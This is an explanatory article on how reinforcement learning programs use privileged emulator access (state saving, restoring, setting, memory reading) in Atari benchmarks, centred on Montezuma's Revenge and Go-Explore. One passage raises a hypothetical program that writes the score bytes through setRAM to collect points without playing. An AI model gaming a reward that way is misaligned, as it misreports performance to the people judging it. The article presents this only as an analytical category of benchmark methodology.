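# Privileged access to simulator internals in reinforcement learning benchmark claims

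## What can a program do to a simulator that a player cannot?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Most of this learning takes place in simulators, such as video-game emulators and models of robots, because simulated attempts are fast and break nothing. Because a simulator is software, a training program can do things to it that a human player cannot. It can save the game and return to that instant, start from a situation it never reached, or read the game's memory. These are forms of privileged access to the simulator's internals. Researchers compare learning methods by their scores on shared tests, called benchmarks, and they disagree about how to interpret a score when the method had privileged access.

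In November 2018, Uber AI Labs announced that its algorithm Go-Explore had solved the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore restored saved emulator states while it explored. According to Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) in *Go-Explore*, the debate over whether reinforcement learning research should allow such resets began with that announcement.

### One game of Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 platform game in which the player steers an explorer through the rooms of an underground pyramid, collecting keys and jewels and dodging skulls, snakes and spiders. Researchers mostly use the version for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and run it in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced the ALE as a common test bed in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. The ALE wraps an emulator, a program that imitates the console's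 hardware, and offers dozens of games through the same few commands.

At each step of a game played through the ALE, the learning program, or agent, receives an observation, which by default is the current screen of 160 by 210 pixels. It then picks an action, one of the 18 combinations of joystick position and fire button. The emulator computes what happens next, and the ALE returns a new screen and a reward, typically the change in the score. The episode ends when Joe loses his last life, and the agent's result is the sum of the rewards it collected. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

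Researchers separate training, when the policy changes, from testing, when they record its scores. In the first ALE experiments, Bellemare and colleagues trained each agent on a game for 5,000 episodes, then averaged its score over 500 test episodes with learning turned off.

An observation shows only part of the game's current situation. A single frame shows the skull in the first room but not which way it is rolling, and many Atari games draw some objects only on alternate frames. The simulator state is everything the simulator needs to compute what happens next. For an Atari emulator, that is mainly the console's 128 bytes of memory, plus registers and timers. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard notation, in which *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the environment moves to state *s′* after the agent takes action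 *a* in state *s*. An environment is deterministic if this probability is always 0 or 1, so that the same actions from the same start always give the same outcome. Almost all Atari games are deterministic. The ALE can add randomness, and by default it now uses sticky actions, which repeat the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the one just chosen.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard because its rewards are far apart. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, break the route to the first key into five parts: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over the skull, and up a third ladder. The chance that random play reaches the key is the product of the chances of completing each part. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, roughly the figure that five parts would give if each succeeded one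 time in fourteen. More generally, if a reward requires *N* exact actions and random play hits each with some fixed probability, the expected wait grows exponentially in *N*. An agent that has never received a reward has nothing to learn from, so at first it does no better than random play. The gaps widen beyond the first room, where Ecoffet and colleagues estimate hundreds of precise actions between rewards.

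### The operations, from weakest to strongest

Every agent relies on two operations. A step applies an action, and an ordinary reset starts a new episode from the environment's normal starting state. In the ALE's source code (copied in *ale-sys 0.1.2* on docs.rs), these functions are `act` and `reset_game`. When Joe loses all his lives, the training program calls `reset_game`, which returns him to the start of the first room. A person at a console can do both with the joystick and the reset switch. The ALE keeps its own reset separate from that switch to avoid odd situations in which the player restarts the game by pressing buttons, according to *Environment Specifications* from Farama, the foundation that now maintains the software.

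Even at this level, a program has the advantage of speed. The console shows 60 frames a second, while Bellemare and colleagues ran the emulator at up to 6,000. The extra speed lets an agent practise more, but a patient enough player could reach all the same states.

In replay, the program records every action that led to some state, such as Joe hanging on the rope, and returns there by resetting the game and issuing the same actions at the same frames. This takes no special function, only record-keeping and a deterministic environment. Machado and colleagues point out that in such an environment an agent can score highly by memorising a good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Randomness quickly makes replay unreliable. Under sticky actions, each change of action has a one-in-four chance of coming late, so a route with twenty changes runs exactly as recorded about 0.3% of the time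 (0.75 to the twentieth power).

Anyone who controls the simulator can get around this. Randomness in software normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. The ALE lets its user choose the seed (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018, *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual*). A researcher who reloads the game with the same seed can therefore get the same "random" repeats, which makes the environment deterministic again for practical purposes.

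Restoring a state means loading a simulator state that the program saved when the agent visited it. The simulator needs one function to copy its complete state and another to put the copy back. The ALE has had both from the start, and its original save command stored the contents of memory, the registers and the address counters. In older versions, one pair of functions worked as a stack, so each load restored the latest save and discarded it. Another pair, `cloneState` and `restoreState`, lets the calling program keep any number of copies. In Montezuma's Revenge, a program can save the state just before the jump over the skull, try a jump, restore the state if Joe dies, and jump a few frames later, without climbing down the ladders again.

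Restoring a saved state can take much less computation than replaying the actions that led to it. Trying 100 new actions from a point 900 actions into the game takes 1,000 simulated actions by replay and 100 by restoring. Ecoffet and colleagues could have used replay because their exploration ran in a deterministic game, but they report that restoring cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

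Restoring a saved state does not require determinism, although discussions of Go-Explore often mention the two together. In poker, an example Ecoffet and colleagues use, no sequence of actions reliably leads to a hand with two aces, so replaying actions cannot reliably recover one. A poker simulator with a save function could still restore such a hand every time, provided the player had held it once. Removing the save function from an Atari emulator would make restoring impossible, but replay would work as before.

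In a game with randomness, a saved copy may or may not include the state of the random number generator, a choice that does not arise with replay. Farama's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) list this as an option of `cloneState` since version 0.7.0 (September 2021). If the copy includes the generator's state, the same actions after a restore produce the same sticky repeats, so the program can search for a jump that succeeds with those repeats. Otherwise, Joe returns to the same spot but the sticky repeats are drawn afresh.

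An agent can also return to an earlier state through ordinary play. *First return, then explore* (2020) trains a Go-Explore policy that takes a destination as part of its input and plays until it gets there. This requires neither a save function nor a deterministic game, but it is less efficient than restoring a saved state because the agent has to make the whole journey each time.

State setting goes further than restoring because it can place the simulator in any chosen state, even one the agent has never reached. Salimans and Chen recorded one human demonstration, about 15 minutes long, using a tool that let them run the game backwards and correct their mistakes. They then started every training episode from a state in that recording. In their example, the agent begins one jump away from the first key. Once it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back to halfway up the ladder,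 then to the near side of the skull, then to the rope, until the agent is playing from the normal start. The agent therefore practises the jump long before it could have reached the ladder on its own. Salimans and Chen acknowledge that their technique requires more control over the environment than methods that imitate a demonstration, which generally start each game at the beginning and do not assume access to the full game states in the recording.

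The same function can restore a state, if it loads a copy the program made during the agent's own play, or set one, if the copy comes from a human's play. A reader has to know where the copy came from to tell which has happened. A program can also set a state more directly by writing to memory. Version 0.7.0 of the ALE added a function for this, `setRAM`, which Farama suggests using to alter a game's dynamics or to study how one byte affects another. A researcher could use it to put Joe in a room he has not visited in that run, though arbitrary bytes may not correspond to a situation the game could produce by itself.

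Reading memory is not part of this ranking because it does not change the simulator's state. It requires the simulator to expose its memory, but not to be deterministic. Farama's current ALE offers the 128 bytes of memory as an alternative observation to the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, a human player has to work out Joe's position and room from the picture, but the game stores such facts in memory as numbers. plangym, a library for planning research, has a module for the game that records Joe's two coordinates, room, level and score. A program can give this kind of information to the agent, or withhold it from the agent and use it to choose which saved states to revisit.

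Theorists distinguish two levels of access to a simulator. A generative model is a simulator that returns a sampled next state and reward for any chosen state and action. Local access is weaker and allows queries only at states already visited, as restoring a saved state does. Bellemare and colleagues call the ALE a generative model because it can save and restore states, but they use the term more loosely, since those functions can return only to states reached in earlier play.

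### Three questions that sort the cases

To compare two methods, a reader needs to know which operation each one used, who used the access, when, and what the access reached.

Privileged access to the simulator may be used by the researcher's training program or by the agent under test. Salimans and Chen's policy received small grey pictures and returned joystick actions. It could not call a restore function, and the software around it chose where each episode began. Bellemare and colleagues also tested agents that plan by searching. Before every move, such an agent tries many continuations in the emulator and picks the most promising action, which takes around 15 seconds per decision. These agents therefore use the emulator as part of how they play. They beat the learning agents on 49 of 55 games, but this kind of access does not guarantee success. Looking one second ahead through every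 combination of actions would take 18^60 simulation steps, about 10^75, and Ecoffet and colleagues note that even the more selective of the standard searches scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

A program can have privileged access to the simulator during training, testing, or both. Salimans and Chen used it only in training, and their finished policy starts where any player would. The search agents have no training phase, so they use it only in testing. Access during testing does not always help the agent. Machado and colleagues describe a protocol in which the evaluator starts each test episode from a state picked at random from a human's game, so that the agent can be evaluated in very different situations.

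A program with privileged access can act on the game's dynamics, read hidden facts from memory, or, in principle, change the score itself. Restoring and state setting act on the dynamics by changing where play resumes, but the agent must still earn every point from there. The ALE computes the reward from the game's score, so a program that used `setRAM` to write a larger number into the bytes that hold the score could collect points without moving Joe. None of the methods described so far did this.

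Benchmark designers can settle these matters in advance by setting access conditions, which list the simulator operations a method may use in training and, separately, in testing. The table sorts the cases above by the three questions.

| Case | Who uses the access | When | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring saved states to explore (Ecoffet and colleagues) | Training program | Training | Dynamics |
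| Starting episodes from a human's game (Salimans and Chen) | Training program | Training | Dynamics |
| Searching ahead in the emulator before each move (Bellemare and colleagues) | Agent | Testing | Dynamics |
| Playing from the 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen | Agent | Training and testing | Hidden facts |
| Writing to the bytes that hold the score (hypothetical) | Either | Either | Score |

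## What did the Atari benchmark's rules allow before Go-Explore?

The ALE has always had functions to save and restore states, but before November 2018 its published guidelines did not settle whether a learning method could use them in training. Those guidelines came from two papers. The first, by Bellemare and colleagues, reported results for learning programs and planning programs in separate tables. The second, by Machado and colleagues, revised the protocol. A main aim was to stop programs from scoring well by memorising a game. It appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018.

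### Separate tables for learning and planning

Bellemare and colleagues treated reinforcement learning and planning as separate problems that could be studied in the same games. In the learning setting, they wrote, the agent "does not have access to a model of the game dynamics", so it has to learn what its actions do by playing. A planning agent searches ahead in the emulator before each move, which gives it a perfect model. Bellemare and colleagues gave planning and model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner uses a model of its environment, as examples of what the save and restore functions were for.

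One of the two planners tested, breadth-first search, tries all 18 actions, then all 18 again from each resulting state, and so on until it reaches its limit on simulated steps. Even with 100,000 steps, it searches only about a third of a second ahead. The other planner, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), searches further ahead along fewer paths. It makes 500 trial runs per decision. At each point in a run, it adds the average reward that followed each action in earlier runs to a bonus proportional to √(log *N* / *n*), then picks the action with the highest total. Here *N* is the number of earlier visits to that state, and *n* is the number of times UCT tried that action there. The bonus directs some runs down paths that UCT has seldom tried. Once a run leaves the tree that UCT has built so far, it continues with random actions, up to 300 frames (five seconds of play) ahead.

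UCT scored far higher than the learning agents on most games. In Asterix it averaged 290,700 points, against 987 for the best learning agent. In Montezuma's Revenge both planners scored 0, while the best learning agent averaged 10.7, about what an agent would average by collecting the first key (100 points) in one game out of nine. A perfect model helps UCT little when its trial runs earn no reward, because all the averages it compares are then zero.

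Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner (2015), in *Classical Planning with Simulators*, tried planners that look for new situations as well as for reward. The simplest, IW(1), from the Iterated Width family, is a breadth-first search with a filter. It treats the console's 128 bytes of memory as 128 variables and discards a state unless at least one byte has a value it has not yet had in that search. With 128 × 256 = 32,768 combinations of byte and value and 18 successors per state, the search generates at most 589,824 states. Without the filter, the number would grow exponentially with depth. The filter helps in Freeway, where a chicken must cross a ten-lane road. The crossing takes at least 240 frames of steady upward movement, which UCT's random runs almost never produce. UCT scored about 0 and IW(1) scored 31.

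IW(1) also scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, even with the filter. Another of their planners, 2BFS, discards nothing. It sorts the states it finds into two queues, one by novelty and one by reward collected, and continues from the best state in each queue in turn. 2BFS averaged 540 points over ten games, but nearly half of that average came from one game of 2,500 points, and Lipovetzky and colleagues concluded that even 2BFS could not find rewards consistently. A learning agent that used hand-designed visual features soon did about as well, with an average of 574 points reported by Machado and colleagues. So nobody had solved the game by searching in the emulator before Go-Explore.

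Search also took a lot of computation. UCT and 2BFS could each simulate 150,000 frames per decision. These experiments limited games to five minutes, or 3,600 decisions, so a single game could take up to 540 million simulated frames. By 2017, learning agents were usually trained on 200 million frames in total.

Lipovetzky and colleagues warned that planning and learning scores are not directly comparable. They described a planner as looking ahead before selecting each action, and a learner as having to produce a controller that reacts to each state without lookahead. Their distinction depends on how the finished program plays, while Bellemare and colleagues' depends on what the agent can access. Both definitions classify UCT as a planner and an ordinary learner as a learner, but they can differ on a program that restores states while it trains and then plays unaided. Such a program is a learner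 under Lipovetzky and colleagues' definition, but its classification under Bellemare and colleagues' depends on whether "the agent" includes the software that trains it.

### A network taught by a planner

In 2014, Guo, Singh and colleagues published a method of this mixed kind in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*. They wanted to beat the Deep Q-Network (DQN), then the best agent that could play at normal speed. DQN is a neural network that learns from the screen, by trial and error, how much reward to expect from each action. Planners scored far higher, but Guo and colleagues called them unrealistic because they need the state of the game, which human players cannot access, and take seconds to choose a move.

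Guo and colleagues used the planner, UCT, to generate training data for a network. UCT played each game 800 times, which took a few days per game on a multicore computer. At every decision, they recorded the last four screens and the action UCT chose. They then trained a network with DQN's architecture to predict the action from the screens.

A network trained this way learns only from situations that a strong player reaches, so it may play badly after its first mistake. In a variant of the method, UCT therefore played only the first 200 games. The partly trained network played the next 200, and UCT computed the action it would have taken in each situation the network reached. Guo and colleagues retrained the network on all the data so far and repeated the procedure until they had 800 games.

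The trained network chose each action from the screen alone, in about a ten-thousandth of a second. The variant beat DQN's published average on six of seven games, including Q\*bert (13,189 to 1,952) and Seaquest (2,701 to 1,705). The exception was Pong, where it scored 19 to DQN's 20, out of a maximum of 21.

NIPS, the machine-learning conference, accepted the paper, but its public reviews show that one reviewer had asked whether the networks were "really valid competitors" to earlier learning methods, since they "still require full access to the simulator". Guo and colleagues replied that the networks needed no simulator after training, and that during training UCT used it only to return to a state and try several actions there. They said UCT made no other use of the memory contents.

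Go-Explore prompted a larger version of this dispute four years later. The reply shows that the finished network played under the same conditions as DQN, which was the stated goal, but not that it learned under the same conditions. DQN could not go back to a state and try something else, and the published scores do not separate the benefit of doing so from the benefit of learning by imitation. The reviewer's point is therefore a valid objection to ranking the two learning methods by their scores, but not to the claim that Guo and colleagues had built a better real-time player.

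### Programs that memorise

Machado and colleagues were more worried about replay, which needs no save function. The original ALE added no randomness and always started a game in the same state, so a memorised sequence of actions worked every time.

To show how far this could go, they described the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit it. The Brute identifies each situation by its history, the full list of actions and observations since the start of the episode. It stores these histories as a tree, in which each action leads to a new branch. In a deterministic game, one try of an action is enough to know its result for good. After each episode the Brute works backwards from the end and updates its estimate of what each action is worth:

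*q̂*(*h*, *a*) = *r* + max over *b* of *q̂*(*h′*, *b*)

Here *h* is the history, *r* is the reward for action *a*, *h′* is the resulting history, and *b* ranges over the next actions. An action that the Brute has not tried has a value of minus infinity. The estimate is the highest total reward the Brute has collected from that point on, so it is a lower bound on the best possible total.

In each new episode, the Brute repeats its best run so far, with an occasional random action. If the change leads to a higher total score, it repeats the new run instead. It deviates less often at points it has passed many times, so it gradually settles on an opening and experiments later in the game. It begins every attempt at the normal start of the game and never restores a saved state.

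In an earlier comparison that Machado and colleagues cite, the Brute outscored the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games. Memorised play could also raise the score of an agent that did learn. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen and colleagues reported that their learning method scored about 25,000 points in Ms. Pac-Man, and about 1 million when the agent also stored successful trajectories and repeated them. From the larger score alone, a reader could not have told that most of it came from stored trajectories.

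Machado and colleagues then ran the Brute and DQN on five games, with and without sticky actions. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training. The last column gives scores for random play, which Bellemare and colleagues measured without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky | Random play |
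|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 288 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 435 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 0.0 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 108 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 156 |

Without randomness, the Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, but with sticky actions it did about as well as random play in all five games. The same actions produced different observations from one episode to the next, so episodes kept reaching histories the Brute had never recorded. DQN's score fell 11% in Asterix and changed little in the other games. Five games are a small sample, but Machado and colleagues also tested DQN and another learning agent on 60 games with sticky actions, and found lower scores than in earlier publications only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. This supports their claim that sticky actions penalise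 memorisation without making the games much harder for agents that react to the screen.

### How sticky actions work

Researchers had also tried to reduce determinism by varying where games start. DQN's developers began each test episode with a random number of "do nothing" actions, or no-ops. A maximum of 30 no-ops allows at most 31 different starts, and after that the game is as deterministic as before. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under this rule, and that the no-ops have no effect in Freeway. Starting from random points in a human's game has the same weakness. It also makes scores hard to compare, because an agent that starts late in a game of Pong can no longer win all 21 points.

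Other researchers added randomness throughout the episode. Some occasionally replaced the agent's action with a random one, but in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single hop over the edge loses a life. OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of environments, instead made each action last a random number of frames, which prevents the agent from responding to anything that happens before the action ends.

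Sticky actions disturb only the timing. Let *a* be the action that the agent chooses at frame *t*, and let ς be the stickiness. The action *A*ₜ that the environment carries out is:

- *A*ₜ = *a*, with probability 1 − ς
- *A*ₜ = *a*ₜ₋₁, the previous action, with probability ς

If the agent keeps selecting the same new action, the chance that the action starts exactly *k* frames late is ςᵏ(1 − ς). (Machado and colleagues print this expression with ς and 1 − ς swapped.) At the recommended ς of 0.25, the new action starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in about 19%, and two frames late in about 5%. The agent can select a different action during the delay. In Q\*bert, for example, it can switch to "do nothing" before it lands near the edge, and the unwanted move will probably stop in time.

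If each action lasted a single frame, a memorised sequence of ten actions, each different from the one before, would run exactly as recorded with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. But agents normally use frame skipping, choosing an action only every four or five frames, and the environment applies it to all of them. The chance of a repeat applies at each frame until the new action starts. The probability that an action has not started after five frames is 0.25⁵, about 0.1%, so nearly every action takes effect, but one in four starts at least a frame late. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late start, but a recorded sequence cannot, so an explorer who jumps a frame late may land on the skull.

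Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions for both training and evaluation and built them into a new version of the ALE. Farama's current documentation strongly encourages researchers to use the default stickiness and report the setting.

### Restoring a state when actions are sticky

A program that restores a saved state does not have to replay the actions that led to it, so it avoids the delays that could occur during the replay. In the ten-action example, with one frame per action, a program that can only reset the game has to start over whenever an action comes late, and needs 67 simulated actions on average to complete the sequence. A program that can save after every action that starts on time, and restore after every one that does not, needs about 13 on average (10 / 0.75). With a hundred actions, an attempt by replay succeeds about three times in ten trillion, while the program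 that restores needs about 133 simulated actions on average. A program that is only exploring does not have to complete a fixed sequence, so it can save whatever state it reaches, delayed or not, and continue from there.

The option to copy the random number generator along with the state is off by default, according to *Atari Environments*, the documentation of a Python interface to the ALE. A program that restores a state therefore gets new delays each time, unless the user switches the option on or uses an older function, `restore_full_state`, which also restores the pseudo-randomness. The program can return to the state either way, but it can rely on what happens next only if the pseudo-randomness is restored too.

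Sticky actions in training therefore do not limit restoring. In testing, where the agent must play from the start of the game, they still make it necessary to have a policy that reacts to what the agent sees, however it was trained, because a chain of restored states does not give a sequence of actions that works from the start.

### What the wording left open

Machado and colleagues made five recommendations for the Atari benchmark, none of which deals with saving and restoring the emulator's state. They recommended that researchers end an episode only on the "game over" signal, tune their settings on some games and test on others, count training data in frames, report scores at several points during training, and use sticky actions.

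Two other passages bear more directly on whether a program may start in the middle of a game. Machado and colleagues write that an episode begins "by resetting the ALE to its initial configuration", but they are describing how agents normally interact with the ALE. As a rule for training, this would exclude any program that starts mid-game, though they do not treat it as a ban elsewhere in the paper. When they criticise tests that start from points in a human's game, they object to the remaining determinism and the choice of starting states, but not to starting mid-game.

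The proposal to use sticky actions as "a standard training and evaluation protocol" applies to training, but it regulates randomness rather than state restoration. A program can restore states and still comply if it keeps stickiness on. Switching stickiness off to explore breaks the rule whether or not the program restores states, and critics later raised this point against Go-Explore.

Bellemare and colleagues did not forbid restoring saved states during training either. The best argument against it from their paper is that they denied the learning agent a model of the game. A program that returns to a state to see what another action would do is using the emulator as such a model, and on this reading its scores belong in the planning table. The best argument for allowing it is that they also offered the save and restore functions for model-based reinforcement learning, which is a form of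 learning. Machado and colleagues did not resolve this. They treated planning as a legitimate line of research and noted without objection that almost all its successes in the ALE used the emulator as an exact model.

The recommendation on reporting scores is the hardest to reconcile with restoring saved states. Many researchers trained an agent first and then measured it in a separate test. Machado and colleagues preferred the average score over the last 100 episodes of training, because with a separate test an agent can explore and play badly for the whole training period and still receive a high score at the end. They called learning during such an unmeasured period an interesting problem, but wrote that reinforcement learning typically expects an agent to keep improving as it gains experience. A program that starts most of its training from saved mid-game states has no comparable average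 to report, because its training episodes are not full games.

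## How did Go-Explore use the emulator?

Go-Explore loaded saved emulator states in both phases of its training, but never during a test. In the exploration phase, it searched a version of the game without randomness for high-scoring sequences of actions. In the robustification phase, it used the best sequences to train a neural network that plays from the screen and copes with randomness. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley) announced the method on 26 November 2018, and Ecoffet and colleagues described it in full in January 2019.

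### Exploring from an archive

The exploration program keeps an archive of situations it has reached, which at first contains only the start of the game. It then repeatedly chooses an entry from the archive, restores the emulator state saved there, explores from that point with random actions, and adds what it finds to the archive.

Go-Explore groups similar states into cells, because an archive of every distinct state would fill up with near-duplicates. Moving a skull by one pixel, for example, makes a new state. In its simplest version, the program converts the screen to greyscale, shrinks it from 160 by 210 pixels to 11 by 8, and rounds the brightness of each pixel to one of eight levels. Two screens that give the same small picture belong to the same cell. Each pixel of the small picture averages an area about 15 pixels wide and 26 high, so a small step by Joe may leave him in the same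 cell, while a walk across the room produces several new ones.

For each cell, the program stores the full sequence of actions that led there from the start of the game, a copy of the emulator state, the score collected on the way, and the length of the sequence. It also counts how often it has come across the cell and how often it has chosen to explore from it. These counts determine which cell it chooses next. With the settings that Ecoffet and colleagues used for this version, and leaving out a negligible constant, the weight of a cell is:

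weight = 1 + 0.1 / √(*c* + 0.001) + 0.3 / √(*s* + 0.001)

Here *c* is the number of times the program has chosen the cell, and *s* is the number of times it has seen it. The probability of choosing a cell is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A cell that the program has seen once and never chosen has a weight of about 4.5. A cell near the start of the game, seen 10,000 times and chosen 100 times, has a weight of about 1.01. The program is therefore more than four times as likely to choose the new cell as the old one, but it can still choose the old one.

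Once it has chosen a cell, the program loads the saved emulator state. This puts Joe back where he was, with the same keys and score, and the skull at the same point in its roll. The program then explores for 100 training frames, choosing an action at each one. The emulator applies each action for four game frames, so this takes 400 game frames, or just under seven seconds of play. At each training frame, the program repeats its previous action with 95% probability and otherwise picks one at random. It therefore keeps to one action for 20 training frames on average, a little over a second, which gives Joe time to climb part of a ladder or run along a platform.

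Exploration stops early if Joe loses a life, whereas Machado and colleagues recommend ending an episode only when the game is over. Ecoffet and colleagues chose this rule because Joe reappears at the entrance of the room after dying, which makes it harder to keep track of rooms from the screen. In the later version, described in *First return, then explore*, these episodes ended only when Joe had lost all his lives.

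The program adds each new cell to the archive as it explores. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the stored actions, emulator state, score and length with the new ones. It also resets to zero the count of how often it has chosen the cell, because the new state may be a better place to explore from. It does not insert the better route into the sequences of other cells that it had reached through this one, because a cell covers many slightly different states and the later actions might not work from the new state.

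This phase produces a set of recordings that work only if the game runs exactly as before. It uses no neural network and learns no rule for choosing actions from what is on the screen. Ecoffet and colleagues ran the phase 100 times on Montezuma's Revenge, for 1.2 billion game frames each time. The first level was completed in 57 runs, one of which also completed the second. On average, a run found 35 rooms and its best recording scored 57,439 points. The game was deterministic, so these scores are comparable with the Brute's but not with those of a policy tested with sticky actions.

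The planner UCT could also restore emulator states, and it scored zero on this game. One burst of exploration in Go-Explore extends hardly further ahead than UCT's trial runs, which lasted up to five seconds. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the difference is that UCT starts a new search at every move and keeps no record of where earlier searches reached. Go-Explore keeps its archive for the whole run, so each burst can start where an earlier one ended. The ability to restore states explains Go-Explore's results only when combined with a way of deciding which states to keep.

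### Knowledge of the game

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version with domain knowledge, their term for facts about this particular game. This version replaces the small picture that defines a cell with a combination of Joe's position on a grid, the room, the level, and the rooms where he found the keys he is holding.

The program extracted this information from the screen, although the game's memory also contains it. It located Joe by searching for pixels with a red value of 228, which occurs only in his image. If Joe jumped from the far right of the screen to the far left, the program recorded a move to the room on the right. It added a level when he left the treasure room, the last room of each level. It recognised keys by their shape in the part of the screen that shows what he is carrying. Ecoffet and colleagues said they did not read the memory because they wanted to avoid using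 information that is not visible on the screen, and because the memory held inconsistent values for position and room while Joe moved between rooms.

Domain knowledge and access to the emulator are separate advantages. Both versions of Go-Explore restored states in the same way, and both final policies received only screen images. Domain knowledge affected which states the program kept and which it returned to. For example, the program gave a large extra weight to a cell if the archive had no cell at the same place with more keys. It also divided a cell's weight by ten for each level the cell was below the highest level reached so far.

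These rules made exploration much faster. With domain knowledge, the program completed the first level after an average of 58 million game frames, compared with 640 million in the successful runs without it. The version with domain knowledge also found 238 rooms instead of 35, in half as many frames, and completed at least seven levels in every run. Both versions had the same access to the emulator, so the gap comes from domain knowledge.

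The version "without domain knowledge" also depended partly on the game. Ecoffet and colleagues chose the 11 by 8 grid and the eight brightness levels by trying different values. When they used the same settings on Pitfall, another Atari game with very rare rewards, the program found 22 rooms but no reward. With 16 brightness levels, it found up to 30 rooms before it ran out of memory, still without a reward. Many situations in Pitfall look almost the same but require different actions, so the program cannot tell them apart from a small picture. With domain knowledge, the program visited all 255 rooms.

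*First return, then explore* removed this tuning by hand. Its program regularly tries new values for the width, height and number of brightness levels on a sample of recent frames, and keeps the values that maximise:

*O* = *H* / √(|*n*/*T* − 1| + 1)

*n* is the number of cells that the sample would produce, *T* is a target number, and *H* measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, with a maximum of 1. The formula penalises a picture so coarse that the frames all fall into a few cells, or so fine that nearly every frame gets its own cell. With this procedure, the exploration phase found recordings that beat average human scores in all 55 Atari games tested. The final score on Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge hardly changed, which suggests that the score did not depend on the hand-picked grid, although other settings had also changed.

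### The cost of returning by replay

Restoring a state saves more computation as the program gets deeper into the game, because the recorded sequences it would otherwise replay get longer.

Lehman and colleagues reported that restoring states let them solve the first level 45 times faster than replay would have. Ecoffet and colleagues give a reduction of "at least one order of magnitude" in their main text, which is a cautious summary of the counts in their appendix. They calculated how many frames the replay version would have needed rather than running it. The last column of the table divides one rounded average by the other.

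| Version | Level completed | Game frames with restoring | Game frames with replay (calculated) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without domain knowledge | 1 | 640 million | 33 billion | 52 |
| With domain knowledge | 1 | 58 million | 1.5 billion | 26 |
| With domain knowledge | 3 | 173 million | 12 billion | 69 |
| With domain knowledge | 11 | 582 million | 151 billion | 259 |

The averages include only runs that completed the level, and 12% of runs completed level 11. The runs in the first row took about 11 hours on one 22-core machine. At the same speed, 33 billion frames would have taken a little over three weeks. Replay would therefore have been slow but possible for the first level, and much less practical for the later ones.

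Lehman and colleagues wrote that Go-Explore does not need this access to the emulator, which "just makes it faster". That is correct as long as the game is deterministic. The ratios in the table measure how much computation the program saved by restoring emulator states under that condition, but not how much it gained from exploring without randomness.

### Training a policy backwards from the end

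Go-Explore used Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm to turn the recordings into a policy that copes with randomness. Training starts near the end of a recorded game, called the demonstration, and the starting point gradually moves back towards the beginning. From each starting point, a neural network learns by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps towards actions that earned more than expected. The program moves the starting point back when a set share of attempts score at least as much as the demonstration did from there. Salimans and Chen set this share at 20%, and Ecoffet and colleagues lowered it to 10%. The program also cuts an attempt short if its score is lower than the demonstration's score was 50 steps earlier. The network is rewarded only for points, and early points count for more than late ones,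 so it can depart from the demonstration's actions to leave out detours and find better routes.

Ecoffet and colleagues report that Salimans and Chen's human demonstration scored 71,500 points and that their best result was 74,500. Go-Explore got its demonstrations from its exploration phase, so nobody had to play the game first.

This is Go-Explore's second use of saved states, and it is easy to overlook because the finished policy does not need them. The program had reached the starting points during its own exploration, so this was restoring, unlike the state setting in Salimans and Chen's experiment, although the network in training had not reached those states by itself. Without a save function, the program would have had to replay the first part of the demonstration before every training episode, with randomness switched off. The replay figures in the table above cover only exploration,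 so they do not include this extra replay.

In this phase, Ecoffet and colleagues added sticky actions throughout and up to 30 random no-ops when an episode began at the start of the game. With a single demonstration of the first level, 40% of their attempts produced a successful policy, so they switched to ten demonstrations, each from a different exploration run, and picked one at random for each episode. All five attempts then succeeded.

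*First return, then explore* also had the network play some of its training episodes from the normal start of the game. These episodes made it possible to plot the average score on full games during robustification, which is close to what Machado and colleagues had asked for. The plot does not cover the exploration phase, when there was no policy to measure.

Robustification took more computation than a single exploration run, averaging 4.35 billion game frames per policy in the version without domain knowledge. The ten demonstrations add roughly 21 billion frames, since 57% of exploration runs completed the first level and about 18 runs are therefore needed to get ten. For the later version, *First return, then explore* reports a total of 30 billion frames for most games. That is 150 times the 200 million frames researchers usually used to train agents in 2017, and it excludes the frames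 that restoring made unnecessary.

Some recordings cannot be made robust at all. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a busy highway. In a deterministic simulator, the program will eventually find a sequence of moves that happens to miss every car. This route is shorter than the detour over a bridge, so the program keeps it and discards the detour. With different traffic, no policy could cross the road reliably, and the demonstrations no longer include the bridge route, which would still work. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open how common such cases are.

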